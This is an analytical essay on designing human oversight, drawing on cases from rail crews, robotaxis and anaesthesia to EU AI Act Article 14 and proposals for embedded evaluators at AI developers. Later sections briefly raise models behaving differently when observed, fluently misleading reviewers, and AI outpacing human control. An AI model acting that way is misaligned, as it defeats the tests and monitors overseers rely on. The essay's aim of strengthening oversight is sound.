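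An operator would have some real work, such as moving a stalled car out of a fire engine's way, but would spend most of the time watching a car that rarely makes a serious mistake, as the Uber safety driver in Arizona was supposed to do. A time limit for clearing a blocked street would target the problem more directly, though it would create fewer jobs. Companies could decide whether to meet it with people aboard, people nearby or better software.

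The unions have had some success. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow more driverless cars in the state, and Rogelberg reports that union leaders were still trying to contain the cars' spread. Public unease helps the unions, since 71 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.

### Nurses who give anaesthetics without a supervisor

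In anaesthesia, the dispute was over which human to require. Nurse anaesthetists are nurses with advanced training who can give anaesthetics themselves. Medicare required hospitals to have a physician supervise them. The operating surgeon could be the supervisor, even one who knew less about anaesthetics than the nurse did. Hospitals did not have to use an anaesthesiologist, a physician who specialises in anaesthesia.

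Nurse anaesthetists and many rural hospitals wanted to end the physician-supervision requirement, and the anaesthesiologists' society defended it. The outgoing Clinton administration abolished it in January 2001. The Bush administration suspended that decision and, as a compromise, let governors opt their states out after consulting the state medical and nursing boards. Fourteen states had opted out by 2005, and about half by the mid-2020s. Governors often argued that rural hospitals could not find enough anaesthesiologists.

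The best-known study of the change is Brian Dulisse and Jerry Cromwell's *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians* (2010). They examined about 481,000 Medicare hospital stays from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that the opt-outs had increased deaths or complications. The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the research, and anaesthesiologists objected to this. They also pointed out that billing records do not reliably show who was in the room and that nurses working alone may get easier cases.

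A bigger weakness is that so few patients die from anaesthesia. Guohua Li and colleagues (2009) counted about 8.2 anaesthesia-related deaths per million surgical hospital stays in the same years. At that rate, Dulisse and Cromwell's whole sample would contain

481,000 × 8.2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 4 deaths.

The number was probably somewhat higher because Medicare patients are older, but a handful of extra deaths would be impossible to detect among the thousands of deaths from illness or surgery. Practice also changed little. The share of cases handled by nurses working alone rose from about 18 to 22 percent in the states that opted out, and from 7 to 10 percent in the others.

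The study anaesthesiologists favour has the opposite problem. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues (2000) found 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 Medicare patients in Pennsylvania when no anaesthesiologist had directed the anaesthetic, which is about 300 times Li's figure for all anaesthesia-related deaths. Death records miss some anaesthesia-related deaths, and a good anaesthesiologist may save patients from other complications, but a difference that large suggests the hospitals or patients differed too. A 2014 Cochrane review found no randomised trials and reached no conclusion about which kind of provider was safer.

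### The machine that sedated patients

Sedasys, a machine made by a Johnson & Johnson company, came closer to replacing the anaesthesia professional. It gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored breathing, oxygen and heart rhythm, and regularly prompted patients through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If they responded too slowly or their oxygen fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

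In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated by the Sedasys machine had smaller and shorter drops in blood oxygen than those whose endoscopy team gave them older sedatives. The trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthesiologist giving propofol, so it could not show whether replacing the anaesthesiologist was safe. An advisory panel recommended approval in 2009, but the US regulator refused it in 2010. The anaesthesiologists' society had opposed the machine.

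The regulator approved Sedasys in 2013 for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, provided an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Only a few hospitals used it, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales. Its failure is often blamed on anaesthesiologists protecting their fees. Their opposition may well have contributed to the delay and the restrictions, and hospitals saved less money because they still needed an anaesthesia professional nearby.

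But hospitals were free to buy the machine after 2013, so its weak sales need another explanation. Many doctors had come to prefer deeper sedation than Sedasys could give. Payment probably mattered more. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the machine cost about $150 to $200 per patient, far less than an anaesthesiologist. But insurers often paid the anaesthesiologist separately, while the clinic had to pay for Sedasys out of its fee for the examination, so the machine cost the clinic more even though it was cheaper for the health system. Some clinics also employed anaesthesia staff and profited from their fees.

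### What moved each decision?

| Required person | Safety evidence | What mainly moved the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fireman on a diesel | Inconclusive | Cost, then arbitration and bargaining |
| Second person on a freight train | Little data on one-person crews | Burden of proof and party politics |
| Metro driver | Few accidents, but no clean comparison | Redesign of the line, with jobs protected in Paris |
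| Robotaxi safety operator | Strong for injuries, too little for deaths | Still undecided; unions and companies are lobbying |
| Physician supervising a nurse anaesthetist | Too weak to favour either side | Rural staff shortages and lobbying |
| Anaesthesia professional at routine endoscopy | One trial, with a different comparison | Restrictions and who paid |

Better evidence did not lead to quicker agreement. Railways removed most firemen without knowing what they contributed, while robotaxi companies have data on hundreds of millions of miles and still face demands for a driver. One reason may be that the firemen's union, like the Paris metro drivers' unions, could give up future jobs in return for protecting existing members. Most ride-share drivers work for themselves, and Waymo never employed them, so they have no contract through which to bargain for a gradual change. A law requiring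 a person in the car is one of the few protections they can seek.

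## How should human oversight of AI be designed in light of these cases?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already sets a general rule on human oversight for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, policing and border control, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The article is law but does not bind anyone yet, so for now it can be judged only by its wording. It was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

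### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text, which has five paragraphs. The first requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose, set out in the second, is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards. The third requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. The provider, which makes the system, must either build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

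The fourth and fifth paragraphs describe what overseers must be able to do. The table lists the jobs people usually cite as reasons for keeping a human in the loop.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Main job it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Catching errors |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Catching errors |
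| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Catching errors |
| 14(4)(d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output | Exercising judgement |
| 14(4)(e) | Stop the system safely | Taking over after a failure |
| 14(5) | Confirm a biometric match, separately from a second person | Catching errors |

No clause makes the overseer answerable for the outcome or mentions public trust, though a named official who can stop the system may end up providing accountability and supporting public trust.

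The fourth paragraph only requires the provider to supply a system that enables people to do these things. A provider can deliver a clear manual and a working stop button to an office that then gives its staff 500 cases a day. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Hallsworth therefore goes too far in writing that the Act does not deal with overseers' skills. He is closer to the truth about their attention and motivation. Neither article sets a minimum time per case.

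The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest, because even people trained to use AI critically can follow its bad advice, as physicians did in one trial Sánchez reviewed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people got better at spotting a system's errors after training that exposed them to some of those errors. A law could require that kind of training more easily than it could require awareness.

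Reporting requirements can also weaken the power to override. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may accept outputs they think are wrong if they have to file a report each time they reject an output but not when they accept one.

The two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a false match. The two people must check each match "separately", and how much the second check adds depends on how independent it is. Suppose each person misses 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, or the second person trusts the first, they still miss 20 percent. Under the recital, both people can come from the same organisation and one can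 be the system's operator, which makes it easier for one to defer to the other.

The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The reason may be practical, since a small border post may not have two trained people on duty. But a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

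### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that the items in Article 14(4) need to be based on a definition of effectiveness, and they propose four conditions. Overseers need causal power, meaning they can change the outcome. They need epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what to do about it. They need self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

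The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the researchers summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". By this test, an overseer who is a moral crumple zone is also ineffective.

Legal rules can do least about overseers' intentions, which depend partly on professional identity and occupational interest. A hiring manager who is told to check an AI system for unfairness also wants to fill the post with the strongest candidate on paper. Someone with a dull monitoring job may override correct outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends designing the job so that overseers identify with it and see their contribution as meaningful. On this view, professional identity can improve oversight. A claims officer who takes pride in catching unfair refusals will look harder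 for them, though this effect may not last once there are none to find.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three things oversight might achieve. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails. Next is error detection. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that synergy is hard to get when the AI outperforms the person, so a rule that implicitly depends on it will often disappoint.

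Gaube and colleagues also distinguish overseers who check individual outputs from those who watch the system as a whole and those who enforce the rules. Some faults are visible only across many cases. If a program refuses people from one district twice as often as everyone else, a reviewer who sees one file at a time will probably never notice. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other.

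### A reviewer with 420 claims a day

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend whether to approve or refuse each claim, and a reviewer must sign every decision. The figures in this example are invented. The office receives 420 claims a day, and the AI gets 5 percent of them, or 21 claims, wrong. Reading a claimant's documents properly takes 12 minutes.

If one reviewer spends seven hours a day on the work, the time available is

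7 × 60 ÷ 420 = 1 minute per claim.

That is long enough to see that a form is complete but not to read the documents. To measure how many errors the reviewer catches, the manager adds 50 claims with known errors over a month and withdraws them before they affect anyone. The reviewer catches five, or 10 percent. At that rate, he catches about two of the 21 real errors each day.

Reviewers also change recommendations that were right. If this reviewer changes 1 percent of the 399 correct recommendations, he adds about four errors a day, and the office would make fewer mistakes without him. The manager can check this by having a colleague reread every claim he changes.

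Suppose reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each claim catch 80 percent of errors and still wrongly change 1 percent of correct recommendations. The office could hire 12 people to read every claim, or it could keep one reviewer and give him 35 claims a day: the 30 that look riskiest and five picked at random. For the table, suppose also that those 30 claims contain 40 percent of the errors.

| Arrangement | Minutes per claim read | Errors caught per day | Errors added per day | Wrong decisions left |
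|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| One reviewer signs all 420 claims | 1 | 2 | 4 | 23 |
| One reviewer reads 35 claims | 12 | 7 | Under 1 | 14 |
| Twelve reviewers read all 420 claims | 12 | 17 | 4 | 8 |

A rule that a person must sign every claim would forbid the third arrangement and allow the second, which costs the same and gives worse results. The second provides only nominal oversight. The fourth provides real oversight but costs 11 more salaries. The third provides real oversight for 35 claims and none for the other 385, although the random sample gives some warning if the AI gets worse. Over 20 working days the reviewer would read 100 random claims and should find two or three errors, so if he found ten, the manager would know something had changed.

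More time does not guarantee real review. If the reviewer sees only the AI's summary of the documents, or needs a supervisor's permission to disagree, 12 minutes of review may catch no more errors than one minute would. The manager therefore has to measure the detection rate instead of assuming it. A test with 50 planted errors is enough to distinguish a detection rate of 10 percent from one of 80 percent, but not 75 percent from 80 percent.

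The best arrangement also changes as the AI improves. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of its correct outputs, they have to catch more than 19 percent of its errors for review to reduce the total number of errors. If a better AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, they have to catch more than 99 percent. The 12 careful reviewers would then remove about three errors a day and add four.

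This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but wrongly refusing someone who cannot pay the rent usually does more harm than overpaying someone else. The office might therefore let the AI approve claims by itself but have a person read every refusal, much like the arrangement under California's law on health insurers.

### Eight requirements and what they cost

The benefits office controls its own procedures, but a rule for a whole occupation also has to survive disputes between people who gain from it and people who lose. The earlier cases suggest what such a rule should contain.

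1. The rule should name the person's function. The 1948 rule on flight engineers did not, which let American regulators change their justification when the first one failed to fit the DC-6. The drawback is that nobody can list every useful thing a person might do, such as getting a child off a railway track.

2. Reviewers need the time, information and authority to perform that function. This is usually the most expensive requirement, since it means more staff or fewer reviewed cases, and claimants may wait longer. Rejecting an output should take no more paperwork than accepting it. Hallsworth also suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises.

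3. The organisation should measure reviewers with known errors, preferably before it relies on them, as Green recommends for government algorithms. Otherwise it can't tell a careful reviewer who agrees with a good machine from a careless one. Preparing the test cases takes expert time, and staff may resent being tested in secret. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured rate may be too high.

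4. Reviewers should keep doing some of the work themselves. A claims officer could decide five cases a day before seeing the AI's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues note that deciding first also makes people less likely to be swayed by the machine, though they like the system less. In medicine, the cost may also fall on patients examined without AI.

5. The rule should state in advance what evidence would loosen or tighten it. The American minimum for train crews came, went and came back with changes of president, partly because nobody had agreed on what data would settle the matter. Utah's phased plan for prescription renewals is better in this respect. A threshold chosen early may turn out to be wrong, and companies may aim for the threshold instead of for safety. It does, however, give whoever has the burden of proof a way to meet it.

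6. People without a stake should judge the evidence. The 1981 task force on airline crews is a good model, especially since the union had agreed beforehand to accept its result. Such people are hard to find in a specialised field and need longer to understand the work. They can also misread the evidence, as the task force did.

7. Everyone who gives evidence should disclose what they stand to gain, including employers, manufacturers and unions. Disclosure is cheap, but it tempts people to dismiss good evidence because of who paid for it.

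8. Employers and workers should bargain over jobs separately from safety. The Paris metro moved its drivers to other work, so they did not need a safety argument to protect their incomes. This costs the employer some of the savings from automation, and it does not help ride-share drivers, who have nobody to bargain with.

These requirements overlap with Article 14 mainly on information and authority. The article leaves the rest to technical standards, deployers and courts. Gaube and colleagues add that regulators will have trouble testing whether an organisation complies, because there is no agreed measure of effective oversight. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors would be a start, at least for systems that handle many similar cases.

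### Is AI too different from an autopilot?

Most of the evidence for these requirements comes from machines that do one thing. An autopilot holds a course and a mammography program looks for cancer, so experts can list most of the ways they fail. A language model in a benefits office may read letters, calculate incomes and write to claimants. The manager can plant only errors she has thought of, but the model may make others. Her random sample partly addresses this problem, because an attentive reviewer may recognise a kind of mistake that nobody predicted.

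AI also changes faster than researchers can collect evidence about it. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its results on interval cancers appeared in 2026. An office might replace its language model several times in that period, and each new version could make different mistakes. This is a strong objection to relying on one large trial but a weaker one to continual testing, because reading 50 planted claims takes ten hours and the office could repeat its test with every new version. It could also return to full review until the new version had passed. That would slow upgrades, and an employer under pressure to save money will be tempted to skip it.

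The third difference is harder to deal with. Hallsworth points out that industrial instruments have always misled people. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed a valve as closed when it was stuck open. A language model can also explain its wrong answer fluently and add sensible-sounding doubts, which a reviewer may take as a sign that the model has already checked itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. In November it had told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

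Planted errors test the reviewer, and they assume that the machine's mistakes are not deceptive. If a model behaves differently when it is likely to be under observation, they will not reveal how it behaves the rest of the time. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting AI agents in real time, and suggest limiting in advance what such systems can do. The benefits office could, for example, block its AI from accessing payments above a certain amount. This moves the human decision from each case to the design of the limits, much as platform doors did on driverless metros.

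### Who oversees the AI developers?

AI companies now use AI to help build their next models. The researchers who know the most about how those models behave work for these companies, which gain from releasing the models quickly. Airlines and pilots were in a similar position over crew size, but in that case the government could borrow experts from NASA and the Air Force.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that included placing teams of outside evaluators inside each leading AI company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded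 evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development overall. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

An evaluator who can only inspect and report is not in the loop, because the company can go ahead without their approval. They are not really on the loop either, because they cannot intervene. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they have knowledge without causal power. The speed limits would matter more for control. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. Together, these measures would give people the time and power to act on what the evaluators find.

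Dave Karpf objected to the September proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), mainly because the industry would be regulating itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to, under threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to join the company they were checking, while evaluators earning the same amount would depend on money from people invested in it.

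The November proposal answers part of this by calling for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported its warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A law could also deal with the pay problem by having the government collect a levy from all the developers and hire the evaluators itself. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is little for companies of this size. The government could also bar evaluators, for a year or two, from joining a company they had evaluated. That restriction would reduce the number of applicants in a field where, as Karpf observes, most people already know one another.

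Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that the proposals would make rivals adopt practices Anthropic already follows. That is the pattern Yandle described. A limit on speed can also suit whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. But Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required them, and a company that wanted only to burden its competitors could have waited. Other sceptics doubt the danger itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Congress can ask Anthropic which provisions it would accept even though they would hurt its business, and ask its rivals what evidence would persuade them to slow down, without deciding between these accounts of Amodei's motives.

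Control over information may be a more immediate test of oversight. The British MP Liam Byrne complained in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to his transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A company can have good reasons to redact, since details of its safeguards could help attackers. But if it alone decides what to remove, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting security or avoiding embarrassment. A regulator with access to the full text could make that decision instead.

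A regulator could also test the evaluators the way the benefits office tests its reviewer. Some of the company's engineers would plant a known flaw in a model, and the evaluators would try to find it. A team that missed most planted flaws would be a weak safeguard, however independent it was.

Staff at AI developers also face the problem of fading skills. An Anthropic employee quoted by Hallsworth worried less about losing particular skills than about no longer being able "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". If researchers stop running experiments themselves, fewer of them will be able to judge the experiments AI runs.

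### "Humans must always retain control"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to reach while it leads the G20 in 2027. Under these principles, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

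Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham also raised the possibility of placing the independent experts inside AI companies, as Amodei had proposed. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, so their agreement does not represent two independent judgements. The institute, however, has its own experts and does not sell AI.

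The first principle describes a human on the loop, since it requires people to be able to step in but not to approve each action. That is probably the only workable arrangement for systems that take thousands of actions an hour. But the principle does not specify who must be able to step in, on which decisions or how quickly, so an office where one person signs 420 claims a day could say that humans were in control.

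The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards could require a developer to show how often its staff notice a planted fault in an automated research system, how long they take to stop the system, and how much it has done by then. Developers will know best how to run such a test, so governments will need experts who can tell whether a company has made it too easy.
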